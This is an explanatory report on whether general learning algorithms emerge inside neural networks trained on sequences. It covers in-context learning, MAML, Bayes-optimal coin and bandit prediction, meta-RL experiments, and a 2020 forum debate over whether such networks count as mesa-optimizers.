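# Learning to learn inside a neural network: can general learning algorithms emerge from training on sequences?

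## What does it mean to learn without changing the weights?

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means training a machine on many tasks so that it picks up new ones faster. In one branch of the field, engineers train a neural network that reads sequences and then freeze its weights. The frozen network still gets better at an unfamiliar task as more examples of that task appear in its input. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do this when a user pastes in two or three samples of an odd format and the model continues in that format. Nobody programmed a learning procedure into them for this purpose. The questions of whether training has produced one anyway, and how general it could be, are older than chatbots.

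### Weights, activations and state

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes while turning an input into an output. They are temporary and differ from input to input.

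A sequence model takes in items one after another and at each step predicts the next item or chooses an action. For a language model the items are tokens, fragments of text usually shorter than a word, and the prediction is a probability for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 100,000. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the training objective, which for a single document comes to

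L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that really came next. To write text, the finished model draws a token from its own prediction, appends it to the input and predicts again. The formula contains no term for learning. It rewards good guesses about the next token, by whatever use of the earlier tokens makes the guesses good.

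A recurrent network carries one list of numbers, its hidden state h, from step to step. At each step it combines the old list with the new item, hₜ = f_θ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), using the same weights θ every time, and computes its prediction from the result. The list has a fixed length, and the network can use information from a thousand items back only if every update since then has preserved it.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps its earlier results instead of overwriting them. At every position, each layer stores two vectors (lists of numbers), a key and a value. When a new item arrives, the layer uses an operation called attention. It computes another vector from the item and scores that vector against all the stored keys. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer blends the stored values in those proportions.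 A transformer's memory therefore grows with the input, and it can be large. Krishnamurthy puts the typical context length of a language model at about 100,000 tokens, with a vector of 1,000 to 10,000 numbers at each position. For both designs, "state" means everything a network carries forward from earlier in the sequence, whether hidden values or stored keys and values.

### Where is the rule?

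Suppose a model with frozen weights reads "3 gives 7, 5 gives 11, 10 gives ?" and answers 21. The rule that fits is 2x + 1, but where was that rule stored?

The weights alone cannot specify that 2x + 1 is the rule for this prompt, because with the same weights, a good answer to "3 gives 8, 5 gives 10, 10 gives ?" is 15, from x + 5. The weights must hold some procedure for making predictions from pairs of numbers, while the state must hold whatever is specific to 2x + 1. The state might contain only the raw examples, which the network processes when the 10 arrives, or it might already contain a representation of "double it and add one" computed from those examples.

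For simple tasks, there is good evidence that models condense the examples into a single vector. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave seven open language models short lists such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query. They copied the middle-layer activations at the final arrow and pasted them into the same place in a second run that contained a new query and no examples. Across 18 tasks, the models kept roughly 80 to 90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% without examples or the pasted vector. When the researchers showed a model examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense but pasted in a vector from a task with "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. These were easy tasks with one-token answers, though, and the experiment does not explain how the network computes or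 uses the vector.

It is less clear what the vector contains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied a closely related vector and found that it is approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples, with attention shifting towards the more informative and less ambiguous ones. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports that, for tasks built on factual relations, most of the recoverable task information lies in a small subspace of the activations, and that swapping the contents of that subspace makes the model answer according to a different relation. Both results could hold without the vector containing anything like a stated rule. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector works as a single representative example. That could be enough for countries and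 capitals, where one pair picks out a relation the model already knows. But one pair of numbers cannot determine a straight line, so at least for arithmetic like 2x + 1, the state would have to carry more.

*Learning without training* (2025) proves that examples in a transformer's input have the same effect as a particular adjustment to its weights. The adjusted model, given only the query, produces the same output as the original model given the examples and the query. One can therefore also describe the model as if it had trained itself on the prompt. But its stored weights don't change, so it loses 2x + 1 when the prompt is cleared, whereas a retrained model would keep it.

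### Outer learning and inner learning

The example involves two kinds of learning. Outer learning is the slow process, usually gradient descent, that set the weights during training. Inner learning is the improvement that happens in the state while the weights stay fixed.

The split is easiest to see where researchers build it in deliberately. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, a network plays four slot machines whose payoffs drift over time. Each training episode uses a new set of machines, and after the network plays them, the outer loop changes the weights to improve play within future episodes. At test time the weights stay fixed, so the network has only its hidden state to work out which machine is currently paying.

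Inner learning need not resemble the outer learning that produced it. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner algorithm may have a different learning rate, a different way of updating, and built-in preferences that the outer algorithm lacks. Gradient descent takes small steps over enormous amounts of data, whereas the model in the example got its rule from two pairs. So we can infer little about how a network learns from its input just from knowing that gradient descent trained it. The review adds that a problem can be new to the inner learner but familiar to the outer one. For example, the line 2x + 1 may be new in this prompt even if training contained thousands of straight lines.

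### What counts as a learning algorithm

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, give a definition that is simple enough to test. Consider any function of the form

({(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}, x′) ↦ y′

A function can take a set of N examples and a query x′ and return a prediction y′. It is a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as N grows.

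In the running example, the first pair, "3 gives 7", fits x + 4, 2x + 1 and 3x − 2, which give 14, 21 and 28 for 10. The second pair, "5 gives 11", rules out every straight line except 2x + 1, but the curve x² − 6x + 16 also fits both pairs, and it gives 56 for 10. No number of examples would rule out every alternative. A learner that answers 21 has a preference for simple lines over that parabola. In a frozen network this preference has to come from the weights, and supplying it is much of what outer learning contributes.

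Real language models pass a test of this kind. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tested them on addition in which every answer is one too high, so that 2 + 3 "equals" 6. The models became more accurate as the number of worked examples in the prompt increased, and two of the newer ones, Llama-3 with 8 billion weights and Phi-4 with 14 billion, were close to perfect with eight examples.

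The definition is about behaviour, and many kinds of program satisfy it. One is a program that fits lines by least squares. Another is a crude program that finds the nearest stored example and returns that example's answer. It would output 11 for our query, which is wrong, but on most tasks it does better as it stores more examples. (Improvement here means improvement on average, since any learner can meet a misleading example.) The definition excludes a network that performs well from the first item and gets no better because it memorised the task in training. High accuracy is therefore no evidence of inner learning unless somebody has checked how accuracy changes with the number of examples. An algorithm that satisfies the definition is also not necessarily general. Kirsch and colleagues treat generality as a separate matter, which depends on the range of tasks on which the improvement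 occurs.

### Three things called learning to learn

Psychologists speak of people "learning to learn". For example, volunteers who have practised a movement task under various rotations of the controls adapt faster to a new rotation than to an arbitrary distortion. Lansdell and Kording (2018), in *Towards learning-to-learn*, class this effect as structure learning. In machine learning, the same phrase covers several quite different techniques, and it helps to ask what changes in each one when a new task arrives.

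In the best-known technique, ordinary gradient descent does the learning and only its starting point is learned. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, called their method MAML. It draws a batch of tasks and, for each task i, takes one or a few gradient steps from the shared starting weights θ:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

Here L_i is the loss on task i and α is the step size. The method then measures how well each adapted θ′ᵢ does on fresh examples from its task, and moves the starting point to lower the total of those losses:

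θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σᵢ L_i(θ′ᵢ)

where β is the step size of the outer loop. The outer loop pays no attention to how good θ is as it stands. It asks how good θ becomes after a step, and answering that involves taking a gradient through a gradient.

A model with two weights, y = ax + b, shows the benefit of a good starting point. From a = 0, b = 0, one gradient step of size 0.01 on the summed squared errors for our two pairs moves the weights to a = 1.52, b = 0.36, and the prediction for 10 is 15.56. From a = 2, b = 0, the same step gives a = 2.16, b = 0.04, and a prediction of 21.64. If the training tasks were mostly lines with slopes near 2, MAML would find a starting point like the second one. But the weights still change, by a rule that people wrote. According to *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), methods that learn a starting point work in practice mostly by reusing features from earlier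 tasks, and discover few new learning algorithms.

The update rule itself can also be learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its weights, traditionally using equations written by people. Google DeepMind replaced those equations with a neural network. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for work published in Nature, describes a "meta-network" that defines the loss each agent trains on. A large population of agents learned under this shared rule, each in its own environment, and the team repeatedly adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have improved the agents' performance. They discovered one version of the rule on the Atari57 suite of video games, then used it to train agents on two suites not used in the discovery, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They discovered a second version on all three suites and then used it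 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. On a number of benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones, and they improved as the team added environments.

This is strong evidence that an automated process can find a learning procedure that works well outside the setting where it was found. However, the procedure is a separate program that rewrites the agents' weights, and an agent without it would stop improving in this way.

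Learning can also happen entirely in a network's activations, with no second program and no gradient steps after training. The network receives examples or rewards as part of its input, and its state changes as it processes them. Kirsch describes all these techniques as a slow loop that tunes a learning algorithm and a fast loop that runs it. When the learning happens in activations, the weights encode the algorithm and the fast loop updates only the network's memory. This report asks whether general learning algorithms of this kind can emerge inside a network.

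### From 1987 to "in-context learning"

Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987), as a student in Munich. Kirsch, whose doctoral supervisor he later became, lists it among attempts to search over learning algorithms written as code, and it was not concerned with activations. Its contribution was the ambition to learn how to learn. In the abstract, Schmidhuber argues that no small number of algorithms can capture the essence of learning, and that a learner needs many strategies suited to different contexts. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (2020), his own history of the field, he counts the thesis as his first publication on the subject.

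Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate the learning algorithms of networks whose weights do. As an example, they converted a network that learns by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, into a fixed-weight one. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, described a way to design such networks. The weights encode a learning algorithm, and signals circulating in loops store what the network has learned, much like short-term memory. Both papers showed that people can construct suitable weights, but left open whether training could find them unaided. Work on recurrent networks trained by gradient descent began to answer that question in 2001.

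The current name, "in-context learning", arrived with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used it for the inner loop, the adaptation that happens while the model processes a prompt, without any gradient update. In a footnote, they said they did not mean their terms to imply either that the model learns new tasks from scratch as it processes the examples or that it recognises patterns from its training.

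## How can ordinary training produce a learning procedure?

A sequence model may have to learn from its input to lower its training loss, even though the loss has no term for learning. If every training sequence came from the same source, the network could store that source's statistics in its weights and make predictions without using the earlier items in a sequence. But if the source changes from one sequence to the next, those earlier items are the only evidence of what the new source is, so training pushes the network towards using them. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how best to use them.

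### The best forecast for an unknown coin

Suppose a program generates training data by simulating coin flips. For each sequence, it draws a new coin's probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1, then flips that coin several times. Before each flip, the network predicts the probability of heads without seeing θ. Its penalty is the log loss, −log of the probability it gave to the side that came up.

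After three heads in a row, the best forecast for another head is 4/5. A coin with bias θ produces three heads with probability θ³, which averages to 1/4 over all the biases, and four heads with probability θ⁴, which averages to 1/5. So out of a million training sequences, about 250,000 begin with three heads, and about 200,000 of those, or four in five, continue with a fourth. With natural logarithms, the average loss at this point is 0.50 for a forecast of 4/5, compared with 0.69 for 1/2 and 0.64 for 0.95. If the forecast were the observed frequency, three out of three, the loss would be infinite the first time tails came up.

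The same counting works for any particular run of n flips with k heads:

P(heads next) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫ θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The denominator is the share of training sequences that begin with this run, and the numerator is the share that begin with it and continue with heads.

Nothing here depends on coins. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, treat any collection of tasks θ that occur with probabilities P(θ). Take some history h, meaning the items seen so far. Among training sequences that begin with h, the next item is x with frequency

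p(x | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) P(x | θ, h)

This is the Bayes-optimal prediction. It averages the forecasts of all the tasks, each weighted by its probability given the history. Now let the network forecast some other distribution q. Its average loss at this history exceeds the loss from forecasting p by

Σₓ p(x | h) log [p(x | h) / q(x | h)]

This excess is never negative. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, the sum of p log(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero because p and q each sum to one. The excess is zero only when q equals p. This holds for each history separately, so the average loss over the task distribution is lowest when the network gives the Bayes-optimal prediction after every history. In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) give a version of this proof and trace it to a 1975 paper by Aitchison.

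The network doesn't need to be given P(θ) or Bayes' rule. Training sequences that begin with three heads come mostly from coins that favour heads, so how often heads comes next in those sequences already reflects the reweighting that Bayes' rule would produce. The network only has to learn to match the frequencies in its training data.

A predictor of this kind also has to improve as the sequence goes on. The Bayesian average assigns any sequence at least P(θ*) times the probability assigned by a predictor that has the true task θ* from the start. Its total extra loss compared with that predictor is therefore at most −log P(θ*), or about 6.9 with a thousand equally likely tasks. This limit is the same however long the sequence runs, so the average extra loss per item approaches zero as the sequence gets longer.

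### Two counts in a hidden state

The coin forecast depends on the history only through two numbers, the count of heads and the count of tails. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads call for the same forecast from then on. One can also write the rule as an update. If n flips have already happened and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then

new forecast = old forecast + (x − old forecast)/(n + 3)

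The forecast probability of heads starts at 1/2. A first head moves it a third of the way to 1, to 2/3, and two more heads move it to 3/4 and then 4/5. The tenth flip moves the forecast only a twelfth of the way toward that flip's outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). This is a learning algorithm whose learning rate falls as evidence accumulates. A network can run it if its weights encode the update and its state stores the counts.

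Ortega and colleagues drew the resulting machine as a grid, with one node for each pair of counts and an arrow for each possible flip. They then trained a 20-cell LSTM (long short-term memory) network on 1,000 batches of 100 coin sequences, each ten flips long. An LSTM is a recurrent network with memory cells that keep their contents from step to step unless learned gates change them. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states along the two main directions of variation, they got much the same grid.

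### The first trained learners

Researchers had been training such networks for eighteen years when this explanation appeared. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used ordinary backpropagation to train recurrent networks on a series of related tasks. At each step, the network also received the correct answer to the previous step, which gave it the feedback it needed to learn each task.

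The idea that ordinary training can produce a learning procedure came out of the fixed-weight networks of the 1990s, whose designers had shown that suitable weights can encode a learning algorithm. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell argued in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001) that a recurrent network with random weights is "simply a very inefficient learning machine". Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can improve it like any other network.

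One set of tasks was the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. The network saw 256 examples of one function, then 256 of another, and so on. After training, its error jumped at each change of function and fell again within about ten examples. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables, with six randomly chosen coefficients, in about 35 examples. That is quick but well short of optimal, since six well-placed, noiseless examples are enough to determine the coefficients. The LSTM was the only one of several recurrent designs that fully succeeded.

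The researchers also looked at what the memory cells held. For the Boolean tasks, four cells held a binary code for the sixteen functions, so the network was in effect identifying which of the sixteen it faced. Functions with continuous coefficients can't be listed this way, and on a family of functions with three parameters, the cells stored three continuous values. The network for quadratics also produced a signal that fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. Younger and colleagues believed that this signal made early errors count for more, which the shrinking step in the coin rule also does.

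### Learning from reward alone

In all these tasks the network eventually sees the right answer, but in reinforcement learning the agent sees only the reward for the action it took. The standard test is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player has a fixed number of pulls on several machines, called arms, whose payoff probabilities are unknown. Pulling the arm that looks best earns reward now, but trying another may reveal a better one.

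An argument similar to the one about log loss applies to reward. Suppose a network is trained to maximize its total reward over a whole episode, averaged over many different bandits. It can base its actions only on what has happened so far, so the best it can do is to choose each action based on both its immediate reward and how much the outcome would help with later pulls. The objective therefore doesn't need a separate term for exploration. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exploration as an implicit requirement, because an agent that identifies its task early gets more reward afterwards.

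Two groups tried this in November 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM with 48 units on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new payoff probabilities in each episode. At each pull, the network received its last action, the reward for that action and the number of the current pull. The researchers then froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new bandits.

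The researchers compared the network with three methods designed by people. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The Gittins index assigns each arm a number that includes the value of learning more about it, which gives the Bayes-optimal policy when the arms are independent. The network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. The plotted results average the five best of 100 training configurations, so they show what training can produce rather than what it usually produces. When the researchers removed the reward from the input, the network's performance fell to chance.

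The learned procedure also picked up regularities in its training tasks. In another set of bandits, the two payoff probabilities always added up to one, so evidence that one arm had a low probability was also evidence that the other had a high one. Networks trained on these bandits did about as well on them as Gittins, and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse when moved to independent arms.

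One experiment tested whether a network would give up immediate reward for information. In each episode, the network made five pulls among eleven arms. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, with the amount revealing which arm gave 5. A random first pull among the other ten arms earns 1.4 on average, while the informative arm earns only 0.55. But pulling the informative arm once and then the best arm four times earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for searching the other arms one by one. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and then the best arm, whereas Thompson sampling searched the other arms even when given the correct prior probabilities.

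*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach with a different recurrent network and more arms. Each figure below is the total reward averaged over 1,000 new bandits whose payoff probabilities were drawn uniformly.

| Task | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
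| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network can slightly outscore the Gittins method in the shorter games because Duan and colleagues used approximate Gittins indices, and because the theory behind them applies to an endless game with discounted rewards. In the longest game, the network scored about 5% lower than the Gittins method. To find out why, they trained the same architecture to imitate games played by the Gittins method, and it then matched the Gittins score. So the network could represent a better strategy that training by reward had failed to find.

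Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where an action affects both the reward and what happens next. With ten episodes in each world, the network scored 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. With a hundred episodes it fell behind, 1,913.7 to 1,973.9. They suggest that ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities of such a world, so it is better to stop exploring early. On this explanation, the network did well with ten episodes because it had learned to stop early without being programmed to.

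### A slow learner that trains a fast one

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that brains do something similar. In the standard account, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between expected and received reward, which gradually changes the connections between neurons. The 2018 theory adds that this slow process trains the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to become a second, faster learner that learns through changes in its activity. The theory is supported by simulations in which LSTMs trained on reward reproduced findings from animals and people, with their weights frozen during every test.

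One simulation used slot machines whose payoffs were steady in some periods and kept reversing in others. A good player should give recent results more weight when payoffs are unstable. The researchers fitted a standard error-correcting rule to the network's choices and found that the network's effective learning rate rose in the unstable periods, as it does in human volunteers. About 37% of the units tracked how unstable the payoffs were. The inner learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer one, which was 0.00005. That comparison is a little loose, because the outer rate scales changes to weights while the inner rate scales changes to an estimate of payoff. The adjustment to instability is better evidence of a separate procedure, because the outer rate stayed constant.

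In another simulation, the inner procedure was a different kind from the outer one. The player chooses between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other's, and one stage yields much more reward than the other. Suppose the player chooses left, lands in the stage that right usually leads to, and gets a reward. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose left again, while one with a model of the task will switch to right because it leads to that stage more reliably. The outer algorithm was simple and model-free, yet the frozen network behaved like a learner with a model. The 2016 paper had found the same pattern in a similar task, but cautioned that other interpretations are possible.

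The best-known simulation is based on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for six trials, and then two new objects appeared. After long practice, the monkeys chose at random on the first trial of each new pair and correctly from the second onwards. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen and tested 50 networks on photographs absent from training. Of these, 14 matched the monkeys' performance. Researchers disagree about whether a network with frozen weights that does this is learning or only acting on its recent observations.

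### Inside the networks

A network could match the Bayes-optimal forecasts by a quite different method. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility on fourteen tasks whose optimal solutions they could compute. Ten were prediction tasks, including coins, three-sided dice and noisy measurements, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten LSTMs on each task, in episodes of 20 steps.

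The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal solutions, including in how their predictions depended on the training distribution. One of the coin tasks drew its biases from a distribution that favours tails. After three heads in a row, the best forecast for the probability of another head is then 4/9, instead of the 4/5 that a uniform distribution would give. Different training runs diverged early on but later converged on the same behaviour.

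To compare the internal states, the researchers fed the same inputs to an LSTM and to the optimal solution. They trained a small extra network to translate the LSTM's state at each moment into the state of the optimal solution (for coins, the two counts). The optimal solution, when started from the translated state, gave the same output as the LSTM with very small errors. The same test in the other direction, translating the optimal solution's state into the LSTM's, sometimes failed.

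Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs store more information than the task requires, which the loss doesn't penalise. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave an LSTM in two different states, and no translation can recover the order of the flips from the counts alone.

In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks did well when the researchers compared only the states. This is probably because a large random recurrent network sends almost every history to a different state, so a translator can recover nearly anything from the state, including the counts. Being able to read the counts off a network's state therefore does not show that the network uses them. The match in outputs matters more, because an untrained network does not produce the right forecasts.

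### What training has to supply

The experiments suggest that the network needs a memory long enough for the task and an input that includes feedback. When Mikulik and colleagues trained networks without recurrence that saw only the last few steps, short windows made performance much worse. Without reward in the input, results were at chance. In pure prediction, the next item provides the feedback, since it reveals whether the last forecast was good.

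The tasks also have to vary while sharing some structure. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, an agent trained in a single maze learns the way through that maze, whereas one trained on many mazes learns how to explore a new one. If the mazes had nothing in common, there would be no general exploration method for the agent to learn.

Training can produce a learner even if no designer intends it to. Ortega and colleagues argue that the conditions can arise even when all the data come from one long stream. If the network's memory can take only finitely many states, some state must keep recurring in an endless stream. Cutting the stream at each recurrence gives pieces that look like separate episodes, each starting from the same memory but with the source in a different condition. Training on the stream then amounts to training on many tasks. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and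 warn that developers cannot easily control what the network learns to learn. This part of their argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment on it.

### What the proof leaves open

The derivation identifies the best predictor but does not guarantee that training will reach it. One requirement is that the network be large enough to represent that predictor. This is easy for coin flips because only the counts of heads and tails matter, and 20 flips can come in more than a million orders but produce only 21 different pairs of counts. When every order matters, the number of cases to distinguish grows exponentially with sequence length.

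The argument is weaker on optimisation. Binz and colleagues note that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that training will find the right one. Training clearly failed to find it for the 50-armed bandits, and for the 36 networks that never reached top performance on Harlow's task. Networks' predictions also sometimes differ from the Bayes-optimal ones for their own training tasks, depending on how many tasks they saw and how long they trained.

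Even a perfect solution is best only on average. If a coin happens to be fair, forecasting a 4/5 chance of heads after seeing three heads is worse than forecasting 1/2. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained to maximise average reward are indifferent to risk, so they value a gamble and a sure thing equally when the average reward is the same. They also act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. The paper changes the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to both risk and unfamiliarity.

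Moreover, the average is over the training distribution. Suppose the ideal coin predictor sees a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails. After eight flips it has counted four of each, so it forecasts 1/2, and after eight hundred it still forecasts 1/2. The order of the flips carried no information in training, so the best predictor for that training ignores order and will never learn the pattern, however many flips it sees.

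## Is adapting to past observations really learning?

In 2020 this question set off a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is often debated. Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, had given an interview about his group's 2018 work on the prefrontal cortex. He said they had started with one learning algorithm and another had emerged "out of thin air". Adam Scholl wrote up the interview for the forum. According to Scholl, it was enough that the system has a memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and its inputs form a series of similar tasks. The result alarmed him, and he took it as tentative evidence that training tends to produce mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for options that score well on some internal objective.

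Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory" (RL is reinforcement learning). A bandit player can't see which arm is best, so any good strategy has to depend on the results so far, trying the arms first and then settling on one. Shah compared this to a network playing the video game Pong, which has to look at where the ball is to know what to do. On this view, past rewards are another observation the network uses to choose its next action.

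Shah's objection was about evidence. He thought it reasonable to describe the network both as "conditioning on observations" and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm, and he couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning that did not learn in this sense. But an observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Anyone who knows the theory expects a well-trained bandit player to use its past rewards whether or not it contains an optimizer, so watching one do so should not change anyone's mind about whether it contains one.

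That seems right about optimizers, but it is a little harsh on the experiments, because training can fail to find the best strategy, as it did for most of the networks on Harlow's task.

### What the behaviour leaves open

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", agreed with Shah that nothing here was new. He added that the experiments were not evidence about the networks' internal structure. His definition of an optimizer depends on that structure. As he later explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities according to some objective. Two systems can behave equally well even if only one of them searches. Abram Demski, who also took part in the 2020 debate, had given examples of both kinds of system in his essay *Selection vs Control*. A chess program considers many moves and evaluates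 each one. A guided missile may have a simple model of its target's location but steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives.

Another commenter suspected a cruder mechanism, in which the network might pick whichever image had brought the most reward in the last ten steps, with an occasional random choice. Such simple rules can perform well. In Harlow's task, the best possible strategy is to stay with an object that hid the food and switch after a miss, so success there cannot rule out a simple rule of repeating rewarded choices.

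Noisy slot machines are a better test. Suppose one arm pays out 80% of the time and the other 40%. A player picks the first arm at random, then repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. The player's chance of winning is 60% on the first pull, 68% on the second and just under 70% on the third. It never rises above 70%, because the player leaves the better arm after every loss and ends up spending a quarter of the time on the worse one. A player who counts the wins and losses on each arm can get close to 80%.

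Someone on the forum made roughly this point in a reply. They said researchers in the field believe that the networks track the statistics the Bayes-optimal solution needs, whereas a rule of repeating whatever won would need only one unit to remember the winning arm. For a simple bandit, those statistics are the numbers of wins and losses on each arm. Later that year, Mikulik and colleagues published a comparison of LSTMs with optimal solutions. It supports the reply, since their networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal player.

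But Hubinger's point still holds. Adding one to a count is not a search, and neither is choosing an arm from the counts, because one can compute the Gittins index for every possible pair of counts in advance and store the results in a table. An agent with four counters and that table would play optimally without considering what might happen next.

### Four tests and four machines

If acting on observations were enough, a thermostat would be a learner. Four tests help to say what is missing:

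- Does performance keep improving as data about the task accumulate?
- Does it improve on tasks unlike those in training?
- Can an investigator read a summary of the task, such as the counts, from the system's state?
- If the investigator overwrites that summary, do the predictions change as if different data had come in?

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 uses past observations without learning from them. Between those limits, its behaviour depends on which one the temperature crossed last, so it has one bit of memory. Anyone can read that bit, and flipping it changes the heating as expected. The thermostat also works in houses its makers never saw. But it controls the temperature no better on the hundredth evening than on the first, and its one bit describes only the current situation, not how this particular house warms or cools. Readable memory is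 therefore weak evidence of learning unless it summarises the task, and coping with an unfamiliar task is evidence of learning only if performance on it improves.

A program that looks up known tasks can become accurate on them sooner than one that uses a general counting rule. For example, a program might know three coins, which come up heads 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and start by assuming each is equally likely. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which one it has. After five heads in a row, it forecasts a 0.77 chance of another. If the coin is the 80% one, that is closer than the 0.86 from the counting rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of heads in n flips. The program's state also contains a summary of the task, which is the probability it assigns to each of the three coins.

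If the program is given a coin that comes up heads 65% of the time, then after 1,000 flips with 650 heads it puts the odds at about four million to one for the fair coin over the 80% coin, and it forecasts a 50% chance of heads. More flips at the same rate lengthen those odds. The program can identify a task it already has a hypothesis for, but it can't learn a new one, however much data it gets.

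This may be a fair model of much of what language models do with a prompt. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed a setting in which pretraining fits a function to a mixture of tasks and the prompt then supplies examples of one task. They concluded that in-context learning here is more about identifying the task than learning it.

After the same 1,000 flips, the coin forecaster from the previous section gives 651/1,002, or 0.65. It stores only the two counts, so the effect of overwriting them is easy to calculate. If "three heads, no tails" is replaced with "one head, two tails", the forecast should drop from 4/5 to 2/5. One more head should then bring it to 1/2. This second prediction matters because a real summary has to keep working as new data arrive. Mikulik and colleagues included both requirements in their formal definition of one machine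 simulating another. A translation between the machines' states must give the same outputs and stay correct after every further input. Their translation from counts into LSTM states sometimes failed, so the trained networks pass the overwriting test only approximately.

The fourth machine fits a straight line by least squares, a method that works for any slope, including slopes absent from every training set. For the pairs (3, 7) and (5, 11) it needs only five numbers: the count of pairs (2), the sum of the inputs (8), the sum of the outputs (18), the sum of the squared inputs (34) and the sum of the products (76). From these it gets the line 2x + 1, and 21 for an input of 10. Changing the 76 to 78, the value that (3, 6) and (5, 12) would have produced, changes the line to 3x − 3 and the answer to 27. If an investigator found such a sum inside a trained network, made the same change and got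 27, that would be good evidence of how the network computes its answers.

Still, the line fitter fits a straight line even to data from a parabola, and the coin forecaster never detects that heads and tails alternate. Each resembles the three-coin lookup, but chooses among infinitely many lines or coins instead of three coins. How well any of them does on the second test depends on which tasks count as unfamiliar.

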